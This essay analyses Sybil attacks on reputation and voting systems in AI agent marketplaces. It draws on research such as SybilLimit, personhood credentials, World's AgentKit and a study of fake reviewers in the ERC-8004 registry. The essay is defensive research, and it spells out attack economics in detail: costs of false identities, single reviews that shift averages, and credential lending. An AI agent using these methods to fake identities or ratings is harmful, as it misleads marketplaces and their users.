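Reputation gives people a reason to behave well only if they can't escape a bad record. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a market in which participants meet in random pairs each round. If both deal honestly, each gains 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gains 2 and the honest partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, a fraction α of the participants leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the history of every name.

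Participants with permanent names can be punished for cheating in the previous round, and almost everyone cooperates. If new names are free, someone can cheat, collect the extra unit and return as a newcomer, so treating newcomers well would make cheating profitable.

The market can still sustain cooperation if newcomers "pay their dues", meaning that established participants sometimes cheat them and they have to deal honestly in return. When few people leave each round, established participants need to cheat in about half of their meetings with newcomers. A newcomer then loses one unit on average, which cancels the gain from cheating and starting again under a new identity. On eBay, for example, a seller might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear but send goods to an established buyer immediately.

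The average payoff per round is then

1 − α/(2 − α),

compared with 1 under permanent names. The loss is about 5% if a tenth of the participants leave each round and 18% if three tenths do. Friedman and Resnick prove that no stable arrangement does substantially better in a large market where people occasionally make mistakes. Everyone could instead agree to stop cooperating after any act of cheating, which would protect honest newcomers, but a single mistake would then bring the market down.

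Several conditions of this model change when the participants are agents. If the market attaches a record to a running process that lasts for one job, every participant is always a newcomer, so the market must attach the record to something that lasts longer, ideally the principal. Agents can also take many jobs at once. The dues cancel the gain from cheating one customer per round, but an agent that cheats 50 customers before the first complaint gains 50 units and pays the dues once. A marketplace can limit this gain by capping the number or value of jobs that a new agent may hold.

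An AI agent's skill is easier to copy than its trustworthiness. Friedman and Resnick treat reputation as a reason to behave well, not as a sign of ability. Customers have little reason to doubt the competence of a copy of a proven translation agent, since it translates as well as the original from its first day, but its owner may still intend to take payment and deliver nothing. If the market lets copies inherit the original's record, the owner can produce 500 trusted accounts at once.

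A cheat can also avoid the dues by buying an established account. Account sales can do some good. Friedman and Resnick cite work by Tadelis in which the prospect of selling a good name keeps its owner honest until the end. However, the sale of an agent's account is hard to notice, because the new owner can keep running the same software for a while. The market could reset an agent's record when its key changes, but the seller can avoid this by handing over the old key.

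An entry fee could replace the dues, since a cheat would have to pay it again after every restart. But people value money differently. In Friedman and Resnick's example, a dollar matters 100 times as much to poor participants as to wealthy ones, so a fee high enough to deter the wealthy keeps the poor out.

"The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms" recommends a *once-in-a-lifetime identifier*, a pseudonym that an intermediary issues only once to each person in each market. The intermediary does not need to know which pseudonym belongs to whom. The applicant disguises a new public key by multiplying it by a random number and signs the request with a key tied to their real identity. The intermediary checks that this person has not applied before and signs the disguised key. The applicant then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on the pseudonym. Participants can still use ordinary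 names, but nobody trusts those, so newcomers with the identifier no longer have to accept worse treatment at first. An agent market could issue one identifier to each principal, provided that the intermediary can tell principals apart.

### Reputation from a trusted starting point

Friedman, Resnick and Sami (2011) distinguish restarting under a new name from a Sybil attack on reputation, in which false identities supply the feedback. *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms* (Cheng and Friedman, 2005) proves that no symmetric reputation function can prevent the Sybil attack. A function is symmetric if its scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on who the participants are. An average star rating is symmetric, as is any ranking that gives no participant a special role.

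An attacker can exploit the function by creating a copy of every agent in the market and making the copies rate one another exactly as the originals do. The function cannot distinguish the two identical networks, so it must give the copy of the best honest agent the same score as the original. In a market with 1,000 agents, this takes 1,000 false identities and no honest reviews.

Scores can resist this attack if they start from participants that someone already trusts. Cheng and Friedman give conditions under which scoring functions based on paths or flows from a trusted participant are Sybil-proof. Suppose marketplace staff vet ten agents, and each rating can pass on a limited amount of trust. An agent's score is the most trust that can flow to it from the vetted ten. If honest agents have given the attacker's identities ratings that can pass on 3 units of trust in total, none of those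 identities can score above 3, however they rate one another, because any trust that reaches them must pass through those ratings.

This protects a ranking but not necessarily a vote. If the marketplace calculates each score separately, the attacker can pass the same 3 units to each of 500 identities and then vote with a total weight of 1,500. To prevent this, the marketplace would have to calculate the flow to all voters together, so the 500 identities share the 3 units.

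In a market that uses such a function, whoever chooses the starting points gains power over every score. Honest newcomers have no score until a trusted agent rates them. An attacker can also earn real ratings by doing honest work, which may cost very little if its agents are copies of a capable one. The limit on its influence therefore depends on how carefully honest agents give ratings.

### Exchanges without money

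Agents might also trade directly, for example by swapping computing time for access to data. A *combinatorial exchange* handles such swaps for bundles of indivisible goods. *On Sybil Proofness in Competitive Combinatorial Exchanges* (Nag, 2025) analyses a design called BRACE, which gives each identity a small random addition to its budget and finds prices at which expected demand roughly matches supply. As the market grows, the most one identity can gain by misreporting what it wants shrinks towards zero.

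This guarantee applies to identities, whereas an attacker cares about the total that its identities receive. Nag proves that if an attack changes a fraction α of the identities, prices move by at most

(L/γ) × α,

where L measures how strongly demand responds to a change in the mix of participants and γ how strongly it responds to prices. The attacker's gain from moving prices has a similar limit, so an attack on 1% of identities has a tenth of the maximum effect of one on 10%. The bound holds only where small changes in demand don't make prices jump.

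Honest reporting remains nearly optimal in a large market if every principal's share of the identities shrinks towards zero. A principal that keeps 5% of them as the market grows may be able to profit from dishonest reports indefinitely. Nag's proof of this assumes that the principal has some profitable way to shift demand, so a large share is a warning sign but does not by itself establish harm.

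BRACE does not ensure fairness between principals when some of them use several identities. It limits the cases in which one identity has a justified reason to prefer another's bundle, but a principal may still have good reason to envy the total that another principal collects across its identities.

Nag also argues that no BRACE outcome can exist if one principal's identities multiply without limit. Nag assumes that each false identity still expects at least a fixed amount of a scarce good. If 100 units are available and each identity expects at least a tenth of a unit, the supply runs out at about 1,000 identities. Since BRACE has a solution for any finite market, a more realistic outcome is that each identity gets less and the attacker takes most of the supply.

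To deter these attacks, Nag derives a cost that is sufficient in a large market. Dividing it by the number of false identities gives the amount that each one must cost in a market with n identities:

K/n^(1/2 − ε) + G/n.

The first term covers the gain from misreporting, and the second covers the gain from moving prices. K and G are constants that depend on the market, and ε is a small positive number. If K is $100, G is $1,000 and ε is small enough to ignore, each identity must cost $1.10 in a market of 10,000 and about 53 cents in a market of 40,000. Nag does not estimate K or G for any real market. A lower cost might also be enough.

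Identities may need to cost more in a large market of agents than the formula implies. The formula's price falls as the market grows, but its first term relies on a result for participants whose preferences are independent random draws. Honest agents that run the same model may all want the same goods at the same moment, so a market with 40,000 of them could have far fewer than 40,000 independent participants. An attacker's copies also add to n, so a market that set its identity price from the total count would lower that price during an attack.

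## How far human Sybil defences carry over to agents

Designers can also try to keep false identities out, and researchers have developed two main ways of doing this for human accounts. Trust graphs use links between people to identify accounts that are probably false. They assume that a stranger's trust is hard to win, but an agent's operator can program it to deal with anyone. Personhood credentials certify that an account's owner is a real person who has not enrolled before. They assume that each person has only one body, whereas an agent has no body.

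### How a trust graph limits false identities

*SybilGuard* (Yu, Kaminsky and colleagues, 2008) starts from a network in which each link joins two people who know each other well, such as colleagues or relatives, and trust each other not to launch a Sybil attack. An attacker can create any number of false identities and link them to one another, but it has to win an honest person's trust to link a false identity to that person. Yu and colleagues call such a link an *attack edge*. If an attacker has thousands of false identities but few attack edges, those edges form a bottleneck between the false identities and everyone else.

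SybilGuard exploits the bottleneck without anyone having to see the whole network:

1. Each participant makes a fixed, random table that pairs every incoming link with an outgoing one. A route that arrives from one friend always leaves towards the same other friend.
2. Each participant starts a route of a fixed length along each of its links. In a simulated network of a million people, a route had about 2,000 steps.
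3. A participant accepts a newcomer if enough of its own routes cross the newcomer's.

Honest people's routes usually cross. If the steps were independent, two routes of 2,000 steps among a million people would have about 4 people in common (2,000 × 2,000/1,000,000).

A false identity's route can reach honest people only over an attack edge. Because the tables are fixed, all routes that pass over the same edge follow one path from there. They differ only in how many steps they have left, and each person on the path registers just one identity for each number of remaining steps. One attack edge therefore admits at most about 2,000 false identities, however many the attacker creates.

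In *SybilLimit*, Yu, Gibbons and colleagues replaced the long routes with many short ones, which reduced the number of false identities admitted per attack edge from about 2,000 to about 10 in the same simulated network. They also proved that any method of this kind must admit some false identities for each attack edge.

This improvement makes the Sybil threshold harder to reach. Among a million honest people, an attacker needs 500,000 false identities to hold a third of the votes, which takes 250 attack edges under SybilGuard and 50,000 under SybilLimit. An attack edge works like a credential that several identities can share. If an edge costs $100 to obtain and admits ten identities, it adds $10 to the cost of each.

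The guarantee has two main conditions. Honest people must be so well connected that the position of a random walk soon stops depending on where it started, and there must be few attack edges. Yu and colleagues checked the first condition on data from the social networks Friendster and LiveJournal and from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. In networks of up to nearly a million people, 10 to 20 steps were enough. The argument for the second is that software can easily create accounts, but winning someone's trust takes effort. Blogthinkbig's *Social networking holds the key to preventing dangerous Sybil attacks* (2014) gave this reason in presenting SybilRank, a related method for companies that run a social network.

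### Friend requests on Renren and Facebook

Trust-graph methods assume that false accounts have many links to one another and few to honest users. Yang, Wilson and colleagues tested this assumption in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011), using data from Renren, then China's largest social network, with 120 million users. Of the 667,723 banned false accounts in their data, 80% had no link to another false account.

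The remaining false accounts formed 7,094 clusters, each with more links to normal users than internal links. The largest contained 63,541 accounts, with 134,941 links among themselves and 9,848,881 to normal users. Each false account in it therefore had an average of 155 links to normal users, or attack edges, whereas SybilLimit only starts to exclude false accounts when there are about ten of them for every attack edge.

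Even the links between false accounts were mostly accidental. Attackers used software that sent friend requests to popular users. Some false accounts became popular themselves, so the software sometimes sent them requests too, and they accepted almost every request.

Normal users were fairly careful. In a sample of 1,000 false and 1,000 normal accounts, users accepted 26% of the requests from false accounts and 79% of those from normal ones. But a refusal did the attacker very little harm, so the attacker could make up for refusals by sending about four requests for each new link.

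Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues, in *The Socialbot Network*, measured how easily software could form such links on Facebook. They created 102 profiles and had a program run them for eight weeks. Each profile sent up to 25 friend requests a day and posted random quotations to appear active. The program first sent requests to 5,053 users chosen at random, and 19.3% accepted. It then sent requests to 3,517 friends of those who had accepted, and 54.6% accepted. Among users who had eleven or more friends in common with the profile, about 80% accepted.

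By the end, the bots had 3,055 real friends, or about 30 each. Facebook blocked only 20 of the profiles, all of them presented as women, after users reported them as spam. Boshmaf and colleagues concluded that friendships on a network like Facebook are no basis for detecting false identities elsewhere.

They report that ready-made bots sold for up to $29 each. At that price and 30 friends per bot, an attack edge cost about $1, and the 50,000 edges needed for a third of the votes under SybilLimit would have cost about $48,000. This rough estimate leaves out running costs and assumes that Facebook would not have noticed 1,700 bots.

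Neither study tested the links that SybilGuard requires. SybilGuard's participants exchange a secret key with each friend, for instance by phone, and limit themselves to perhaps 30 friends. Accepting an online friend request takes much less trust. The Renren data also cover only accounts that the company caught, many of which spread advertising and so needed real friends as an audience. An attacker who only wants votes might leave a different pattern. The studies therefore rule out ordinary friend lists as a source of trust links, but not a network built on closer relationships. Such a network would be hard to build, because online services have friend lists but rarely know whom their users would trust with a key.

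### What would make a link between agents costly

Agents do not have relatives or old colleagues, so a trust graph for agents would have to use records of their dealings, such as payments, completed contracts and delegations. SybilLimit, by Yu and colleagues, describes links from past transactions as much weaker than the social trust it assumes.

Links based on payments are the easiest to obtain. An attacker's agent can buy something small from each of many honest agents, and every purchase creates a link. According to The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing*, the payments company Circle has tested a service that lets agents make payments of less than a cent without transaction fees. At one cent each, 50,000 attack edges would cost $500. A minimum payment would raise the price, but the attacker would still receive what it bought.

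An attacker can profit from the completed contracts that give it attack edges. Suppose its translation agent charges $1 for a job that costs ten cents in computing. Every satisfied customer gives the attacker an attack edge and 90 cents of profit. The customer has learned that the agent translates well, but not whether its owner runs 500 other agents. In a human trust graph, a friend has at least some idea of who the other person is.

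Delegations are more promising because the delegating party can lose something. If a company lets an agent spend up to $10,000 of its money, it has a reason to find out who controls that agent. Some delegations, such as permission to read a public calendar, put almost nothing at risk, so a trust graph would have to weight each link by the amount at risk.

A marketplace could create that risk directly. Suppose an agent's owner must put up $50 to vouch for another agent and forfeits it if the marketplace finds that the other agent is a duplicate. If the marketplace detects 20% of duplicates, vouching for one costs $10 on average, and no rational owner would sell a link for less. With ten false identities per link, this adds only $1 to the cost of each identity. An attacker who vouches for its own agents faces the same average loss, so the protection depends on how many duplicates the marketplace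 can detect.

Takeovers are also a problem, because SybilLimit treats a compromised participant as false, which turns all of that participant's links to honest people into attack edges. The limit of 30 friends keeps the damage from one takeover to about 300 extra identities. But a popular booking agent might have 10,000 customers, and hijacking it would create enough attack edges for 100,000 false identities. Limiting the agent to 30 links would prevent this but would discard nearly all the information about whom it deals with.

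The other condition, a well-connected honest network, may also fail. *SoK*, by Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, relates trust-graph defences to random walks and to methods for finding communities in a network. A company's 200 purchasing and bookkeeping agents might deal mostly with one another, which would make them look like a cluster of false identities. They share one controller but are not attacking anyone.

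A marketplace could avoid most of these problems by drawing the graph between the agents' principals. Friends and colleagues would vouch for one another as before, and each agent would inherit its principal's position in the graph. The method would have the same strengths and weaknesses as it does for people. The marketplace would also need to limit the number of agents per principal.

### One credential per person and issuer

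*Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a direct way to count people. An issuer, such as a government, checks that an applicant is a real person who has not already received a credential from it. The holder can then use a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method of showing that a statement is true without disclosing anything else, to prove to any website that they have a valid credential without revealing which one.

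Each person has a different pseudonym on each website. A site can recognise a returning holder but cannot match them with a user of another site, even if the two sites and the issuer share their records. The scheme relies on software being unable to appear in person as a human or to break modern cryptography. Issuers that accept a selfie or a video call instead of a physical check lose much of this protection, because AI can fake both.

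The credential lets a website set limits per person, such as three accounts or one free trial. The website could also suspend a holder who breaks the rules, which prevents them from starting again under a new name.

Adler and colleagues do not want a single issuer, because it would have too much power over who can take part online. They prefer several issuers that each give a person one credential, so a person can have more than one, but not an unlimited number.

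The proposal lets a person attach their credential to the agents that act for them. A website could then see that several agents have the same principal without learning who that is. In one of the paper's examples, a buyer uses several personas to make very low offers for an item so that the seller underestimates its value. If all the offers came from agents with the same pseudonym, the seller would know that one buyer had made them.

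### How many agents one person can field

The maximum number of agents per person is easy to calculate. If a marketplace accepts k issuers and allows a agents per credential, one person can register up to

k × a

agents. Because the credentials are unlinkable, the marketplace cannot tell that two credentials from different issuers belong to the same person. The privacy protection is thus the reason that the number of issuers multiplies the limit.

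Suppose an attacker again needs 500 false agents to get a third of the votes in a marketplace. The last column uses an invented rent of $2 per credential.

| Issuers accepted | Agents per credential | Agents per person | People needed | Credentials needed | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 500 | 500 | $1,000 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | 167 | 167 | $334 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 167 | 500 | $1,000 |
| 3 | 3 | 9 | 56 | 167 | $334 |
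| 5 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 50 | $100 |

Accepting more issuers reduces the number of accomplices an attacker has to find, but doesn't change the total rent if each credential has the same price. A larger quota reduces both. Sample code for Self Protocol's *Self Agent ID*, a registry that ties agents to passport checks, sets the quota at three.

A generous quota helps the attacker more than it helps honest users because the attacker will use all of it. The marketplace can prevent this by giving each credential one vote, however many agents it supports. The quota would then limit how many agents a person can run without affecting their voting power, and an attacker would need 500 credentials in every row of the table.

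### Lending and authentication farms

These numbers are based on the assumption that an attacker can find people who will lend their credentials. Adler and colleagues warn that holders may sell credentials and that thieves may steal them. They also expect "authentication farms" if holders can lend credentials secretly, with people passing the personhood check and then handing their accounts to software. They compare this to the existing trade in CAPTCHA solving, where bots send each puzzle to a human worker who solves it for a fraction of a cent.

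The attack in the table would need only a small share of credential holders to lend. The Defiant reports that World, the largest system of this kind, has verified nearly 18 million people. The 500 credentials in the table's first row amount to fewer than 3 for every 100,000 of those people. The risk of suspension for lending matters only to holders who want to use the marketplace themselves, and most holders of a widely used credential will never have heard of that marketplace.

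Unlinkability could also make borrowing a credential cheaper. A person could lend the same credential to a different borrower on each of 200 websites, and no site could detect its use on the others. If the lender wanted $20 a month in total, each borrower would pay only ten cents a month. Sellers of phone verifications already spread the price of a SIM card across platforms in this way.

The proposal's main protection is to make credentials expire or to require holders to authenticate again at intervals, so that a buyer has to keep paying. Suppose a holder sells a credential for $10 and charges $3 for help with each later check. With monthly checks, using the credential for a year costs $46 instead of $10. This works only if the check requires the original holder, because an attacker can automate any task that software can pass.

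Agents also remove a useful sign that a credential has been lent. Adler and colleagues suggest that a website that bans automated accounts could look for software-like behaviour, such as activity at all hours. On a marketplace for agents, every account is active at all hours. An agent working for the credential's holder and one working for a borrower can behave identically, and both carry a valid credential.

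It is an open question how much of this happens in practice. *Personhood credentials* makes a proposal but does not test it. It reports that World's predecessor had 6 million sign-ups in July 2024 and that two smaller systems, Proof of Humanity and Idena, had about 17,000 and several thousand members in 2022. It leaves the question of whether such systems meet its requirements to later research. Sign-ups show that people are willing to enrol, but not how many later lend their credentials or at what price.

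### Counting people behind agents

Supporters of personhood checks for agents argue that somebody has to limit what each person can take. In DefiLlama's *World Foundation Research Engineer on Agentic Coding and proof-of-human*, a World Foundation engineer argues that once agents can pay for things by themselves, they can buy up scarce goods such as concert tickets, and that charging a price does not make the distribution fair. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends a stricter version of the same idea, with at most one root credential per person. Each agent would be visibly bound to its principal, so that a reputation system could disregard many endorsements that all lead back to one person.

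World launched a version of this, called AgentKit, in March 2026. According to Browserbase, a company that provides web browsers for agents, the owner must first have their identity verified by an Orb, World's iris-scanning device. A one-time transaction then links the agent's digital wallet to that person in a public register called AgentBook.

Exa's *What is AgentKit?* describes how a search service for agents uses the register:

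1. An agent asks for a search without paying, and Exa replies with a challenge.
2. The agent signs the challenge with its wallet.
3. Exa checks the signature and looks up the wallet in AgentBook, which returns an anonymous number for the person behind it.
4. If that person has free requests left this month, Exa answers. Otherwise the agent has to pay.

Each person gets 100 free requests a month, which Exa counts separately for its two services. All of a person's agents share this allowance, so registering 500 agents gives them no extra requests. This is better than limiting the number of agents, because honest users can run as many as they like and an attacker still has to find another verified person for every further 100 requests.

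World also tested the idea with a sale of 500 hats to agents. Unchained's *World expands AgentKit* reports that each verified person could buy one, however many agents they had, and that buyers in four countries claimed all 500. The sale showed that counting people rather than agents works, but a hat is not worth much trouble to an attacker, so the sale is weak evidence about lending.

Lending a credential looks easy in this design, because registration happens only once and none of Exa's steps checks whether the person who registered the wallet still controls the agent. If a hundred searches are worth 50 cents, few people will bother to lend a credential and few attackers will pay for one. But if a ticket resells for a $100 profit, an attacker could pay a lender $50 and still gain. This kind of personhood limit is therefore most convincing where each person's share is worth little.

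### The case for another basis

Critics argue that personhood does not suit agents at all. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* points out that agents have neither a body nor a legal existence, and that their operators can copy them at machine speed. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how agents use blockchains, concludes that neither biometric checks nor social graphs carry over to agents. It suggests replacing them with fingerprints that identify a model, statements from operators, and money that an agent's owner locks up as collateral.

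Neither model fingerprints, operators' statements nor collateral would establish that two agents have different controllers. A model fingerprint would give the same result for 500 copies run by an attacker and for 500 agents whose honest owners chose the same model. An operator's statement is only as reliable as the operator, who may be the attacker. Collateral, like any deposit, only makes each identity more expensive. These measures could still be useful with other evidence, for example if a trusted hosting company confirmed which customer runs each agent.

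*How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal analysis of how to tell agents apart, argues that an AI agent's identity does not depend on physical continuity, which agents have little of, and looks to psychological features instead. This is a sensible way to decide whether an agent that caused harm last month still exists after an update, but it works less well for allocating votes. Five hundred identical copies might count as one agent, which would stop a crude attack, but the operator could give each copy a different persona. Two customers who bought the same agent might also have to share a vote.

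The critics are right that an issuer cannot give an agent a personhood credential in its own right. World and Adler et al. instead propose counting people and letting agents inherit their verified status. The objection about bodies and copying does not defeat this approach, because copying an agent does not produce another verified person.

Counting agents by their owners fails when the owner does not control the agent. Agents hijacked by one attacker, for example, still count as belonging to different people. An agent that acts against its owner's wishes causes the same problem. Some agents may have no owner who is willing to be counted, such as an open-source model that someone has left running on a rented server. A marketplace can refuse to give these agents votes, but it then needs another rule for any honest ones among them.

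### Privacy, exclusion and firms

Privacy is the most common objection to personhood checks. The Defiant's report on AgentKit notes that regulators have suspended or investigated World's operations and that critics object to its iris scans. Adler and colleagues argue that a credential does not have to use biometrics. A government could issue one to everyone with a tax number and would not learn where they used it.

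However, their version depends on giving each website a different pseudonym. AgentKit uses a shared register. If the register returns the same number to every service, services could compare records and follow one person's agents from site to site. The number doesn't reveal a name by itself, but a single purchase with a delivery address could link it to one.

Exclusion is a harder problem. Adler and colleagues report that about 850 million people have no official identity document and that 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for use online. The first figure is roughly a tenth of the world's population, so a system that required a government document from everyone could accept at most about 90% of its users if they were typical of the world, which is below the 95% acceptance rate in the council example. Accepting other issuers would help, but it would raise the limit per person.

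Making the credential optional does not fully solve this, because honest users have a reason to show one, which makes anyone without one look suspicious. Exa's approach is milder, since an agent without a verified owner can still pay for each search. Payment is a reasonable alternative for a service that sells searches, but a forum that sold votes to people without documents would let attackers buy them too.

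Any system that counts people has trouble with firms. A company with 200 agents and a limit of three per person would have to borrow credentials from 67 employees, and would lose up to three agents whenever one of those employees left. It would also be training its staff to lend their credentials. Charging for use beyond a free allowance avoids this, because the company can run all 200 agents on one person's credential and pay for the extra requests.

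A marketplace could allocate votes using credentials from a company register, but one person can own many companies. If setting up a company costs $100 and each company may run 50 voting agents, 500 false agents cost $1,000. With one vote per company, 500 votes would cost $50,000, but a firm with thousands of employees would have no more say than a shell company. No single way of counting votes works well for both people and firms, so a marketplace has to decide whom its votes should represent before it chooses a credential.

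### Which assumptions carry over

The verdicts in the table apply to a system that admits agents from many owners.

| Assumption | Evidence from people | For agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| False identities have few links to honest participants | False on Renren and Facebook; not tested for close relationships | Fails for payments and completed jobs; untested where the voucher risks money | An attacker can buy cheap services or earn links by doing honest work |
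| Honest participants form one well-connected network | Held in three networks of up to nearly a million people | Untested | Agents of one firm may deal mainly with one another |
| Each participant can keep to a small number of links | SybilGuard suggests about 30 | Fails for agents with many customers | A single takeover can create thousands of attack edges |
| Running more identities takes more human effort | Weakened by software even in 2011, when one program ran 102 profiles | Fails | Agents do the work themselves |
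| Software cannot enrol as a person | Holds if the issuer checks in person; weak for selfies and video calls | Holds on the same condition | The issuer examines the owner, not the agent |
| One person can get only a limited number of credentials | Depends on honest issuers that detect duplicates | Holds in part | The limit is k × a agents per person, and it applies to owners, not to whoever controls the agents |
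| The person who enrolled is the one who benefits | Adler and colleagues expect lending wherever holders can hide it | Untested, and harder to check | A borrower's agent can behave exactly like the holder's |
| Suspending a credential deters abuse | Plausible if the holder values the service | Holds in part | A borrower loses only the rent, and the lender may not use the service |
| One allowance per person is fair to honest users | Excludes people without documents if issuers require them | Holds in part | It suits free trials and scarce goods, but not votes for firms |

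## Sybil behaviour measured in public agent systems

Researchers have begun to measure false identities in two public systems built for agents: ERC-8004, the set of registries that record agents and their ratings on blockchains, and Moltbook, the social network for agents. Outsiders can see almost everything the identities do there, but not who controls them, so each study has to infer common control from a sign such as shared funding, close timing or duplicate text.

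### Who is in the ERC-8004 registry

Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every registration and review in the registry on three blockchains, from its launch on each in late January or early February 2026 to 13 May. By then the registry had 173,473 agents.

| Blockchain | Agents | Agents with a valid file that lists a service | Reviewers | Rated agents | Reviews |
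|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 32,343 | 3% | 618 | 1,559 | 3,058 |
| BNB Smart Chain | 90,145 | 4% | 76 | 4,310 | 29,444 |
| Base | 50,985 | 15% | 3,073 | 28,592 | 122,798 |

An agent's entry can link to a file that describes the agent and lists its services. On Ethereum, 53% of entries have no link, and on every chain most agents are placeholders. The study describes the listed services as live in its summary, but its classification checks only that a valid file lists a service, so the share of agents with a working service may be lower.

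Ownership records are weak evidence of how many controllers there are. On Ethereum, 1% of the wallets own 58.5% of the agents. A few large operators could explain this concentration, but so could platforms that register agents for their customers. An account associated with one such platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 entries on Base and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses.

BNB Smart Chain has the opposite pattern. Ownership there is spread widely, but 49,187 agents, almost all of them on that chain, share a single description of a trading agent. This record could come from thousands of customers using one company's product or from one operator who opened a new wallet for each agent.

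### Four conditions for a trustworthy score

The attacker in Xiong and colleagues' model can create any number of ordinary blockchain accounts and pays only transaction fees. Posting a review requires no deposit, registration or previous dealings with the agent. The registry's only check stops an agent's owner or authorised operator from rating it, and an owner can get round this by reviewing from a new account.

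Against this attacker, a score deserves trust only if it meets four conditions:

- All the ratings measure the same thing on the same scale.
- A few hostile ratings cannot move the score as far as the attacker likes.
- Each rating comes from a real dealing between the reviewer and the agent.
- Changing the score costs more than the attacker can gain from it.

Xiong and colleagues find that the registry meets none of them. Reviewers choose their own labels and scales, so ratings are often not comparable. On Ethereum, some reviewers who use the label "review" score out of 5 and others out of 100, so a perfect 5 can lower an average. On Base, most of the values above 100 are revenue figures rather than ratings.

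Between 95% and 100% of reviews on each chain cite no payment or task as evidence that the reviewer dealt with the agent. Some reviewers might have paid without mentioning it, so the researchers also searched for payments that reviewers on Base had sent in the form agents normally use. Only 6.2% of these reviewers had ever sent one, even counting payments to parties they never reviewed.

### How one review moves an average

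The registry can return a plain average, and it accepts values of up to 10^38 in either direction. If an agent has n reviews with an average of m, one more review can move the average to any target τ. Its value has to be

(n + 1)τ − nm.

For an agent with 20 reviews that average 80, a single review of 290 raises the average to 90. The most-reviewed agent in the data has 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and one review of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

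Capping scores between 0 and 100 removes this shortcut. An attacker who can give at most 100 needs

k = n(τ − m)/(100 − τ)

reviews, rounded up. For the agent with 20 reviews, k is 20 × 10/10, so the attacker needs 20 reviews instead of one. Pulling a high score down takes fewer reviews in proportion. To push the most-reviewed agent below 90, an attacker would need 171 reviews of zero, about a ninth of the number the agent already has.

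A cap alone would not protect the registry, because reviews are cheap. The median fee for posting one is $0.055 on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base. At the Base price, the 20 reviews cost about five cents and the 171 cost 46 cents. The attacker doesn't need extra identities, since one account can review the same agent repeatedly, as an account on Base did 1,181 times. The number of identities would matter only if the registry also limited how many reviews each account could give an agent.

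These calculations apply to a client that averages every review. The ERC-8004 specification warns against this and requires a client to name the reviewers whose ratings it wants. A good list would protect the client from ratings by unknown reviewers, much as starting from trusted participants protects a score. But somebody has to compile the list, and Xiong and colleagues report that the services expected to rate reviewers do not yet exist.

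### Is manipulation worth the fee?

On every chain, the median agent needs only one extra review to reach an average of 90, so the median cost of manipulation is the fee for one review. Xiong and colleagues compare this fee with the payments that agents on Base received. Among agents with at least one traceable payment, the median total was $0.70, or 259 times the fee, and the mean was $16.74.

The seventy cents is the median agent's total earnings, not the amount a false review would add. But the attacker would break even by gaining about 0.4% of that total, so the conclusion holds even if a false review adds only a small fraction of it. The estimate of each agent's payments is also low, because it leaves out money sent to shared wallets and money paid through escrow, where a third party holds it until the job is done.

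Attacking the median agent would yield a tiny sum in absolute terms, so an attacker would have to manipulate many agents, or pick the few that earn much more, to make a substantial profit. Both are easy because the fee is low.

### Linking reviewers by their first funder

To look for manipulation that had already happened, Xiong and colleagues used the fact that a new blockchain account can do nothing until somebody sends it money for fees. Their method has four steps:

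1. Find the account that first sent money to each reviewer.
2. Group reviewers whose funding leads back to the same account, including cases where one reviewer funded another.
3. Merge groups on different blockchains if the same address funded both.
4. Leave out smart contracts (programs that run on the blockchain) as first funders.

The method flags most reviewers on all three chains. The researchers then removed every flagged reviewer's ratings to see what remained.

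| Blockchain | Flagged reviewers | Share of reviews they wrote | Rated agents left with no reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethereum | 73.5% | 41.4% | 15.8% |
| BNB Smart Chain | 59.2% | 96.3% | 77.9% |
| Base | 90.6% | 92.6% | 86.8% |

Another table in the study gives slightly different results for the last column (15.5%, 72.3% and 89.4%). The two versions differ more for agents that still have some reviews after the flagged ones are removed. On Base, removing the flagged ratings raises the median agent's score by 0.2 points in one version and by 9.0 in the other. In both versions, scores fall on Ethereum and rise on BNB Smart Chain. Flagged reviewers on BNB Smart Chain gave lower ratings than everyone else, which would be unusual if they were trying to promote the agents they reviewed.

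### Exchanges and other shared funders

Many people fund a new account by withdrawing coins they bought on an exchange. These coins come from the exchange's "hot wallet", an account that serves many customers. Hot wallets are often ordinary accounts, so excluding smart contracts does not remove them, and the study describes no separate filter for exchanges. Two strangers who used the same exchange could therefore be put in one group. If the exchange uses the same address on several blockchains, its customers on all of them would join the group too. A platform that pays the first fees for its customers' agents would have the same effect.

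Researchers who study airdrops, in which a project gives free tokens to its early users, have dealt with similar problems. In *Fighting Sybils in Airdrops*, Liu and Zhu (2022) look for both one account sending money to many others and similar activity among accounts. They warn that similar activity alone can be a coincidence, as when many users follow the same online tutorial. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025), which Xiong and colleagues cite, used a commercial database of address labels to exclude hot wallets and other institutional addresses.

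If half of the flagged reviewers on Base were false positives, such as ordinary exchange customers, the flagged share of reviewers there would fall from 90.6% to 45.3%. On BNB Smart Chain, false positives could greatly reduce the flagged share of reviewers but not the flagged share of reviews. The method flags 45 of the chain's 76 reviewers. Of these, 20 accounts with the same funder wrote 21,863 reviews, 74% of the chain's total. They rated the same agents about eight times each on average, and 73% of their scores were exactly 70. Honest customers are unlikely to behave like this. If the other 25 flagged reviewers were all innocent, the flagged share of reviewers would drop from 59.2% to 26.3%, but the flagged share of reviews would still be 74%.

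False positives look most plausible on Ethereum. Flagged reviewers there wrote fewer than three reviews each on average, while the others wrote about eleven. The flagged reviewers covered 81% of the rated agents that list a service, and removing their reviews lowers the median score of the agents that still have reviews by 15.9 points. Xiong and colleagues suggest that attackers chose the most valuable targets, but satisfied customers would also review agents that offer a service and rate them highly. All 40 Ethereum reviews that cite a payment or a task come from flagged reviewers. Xiong and colleagues reasonably treat these citations as unverified claims, but a real customer would also provide them.

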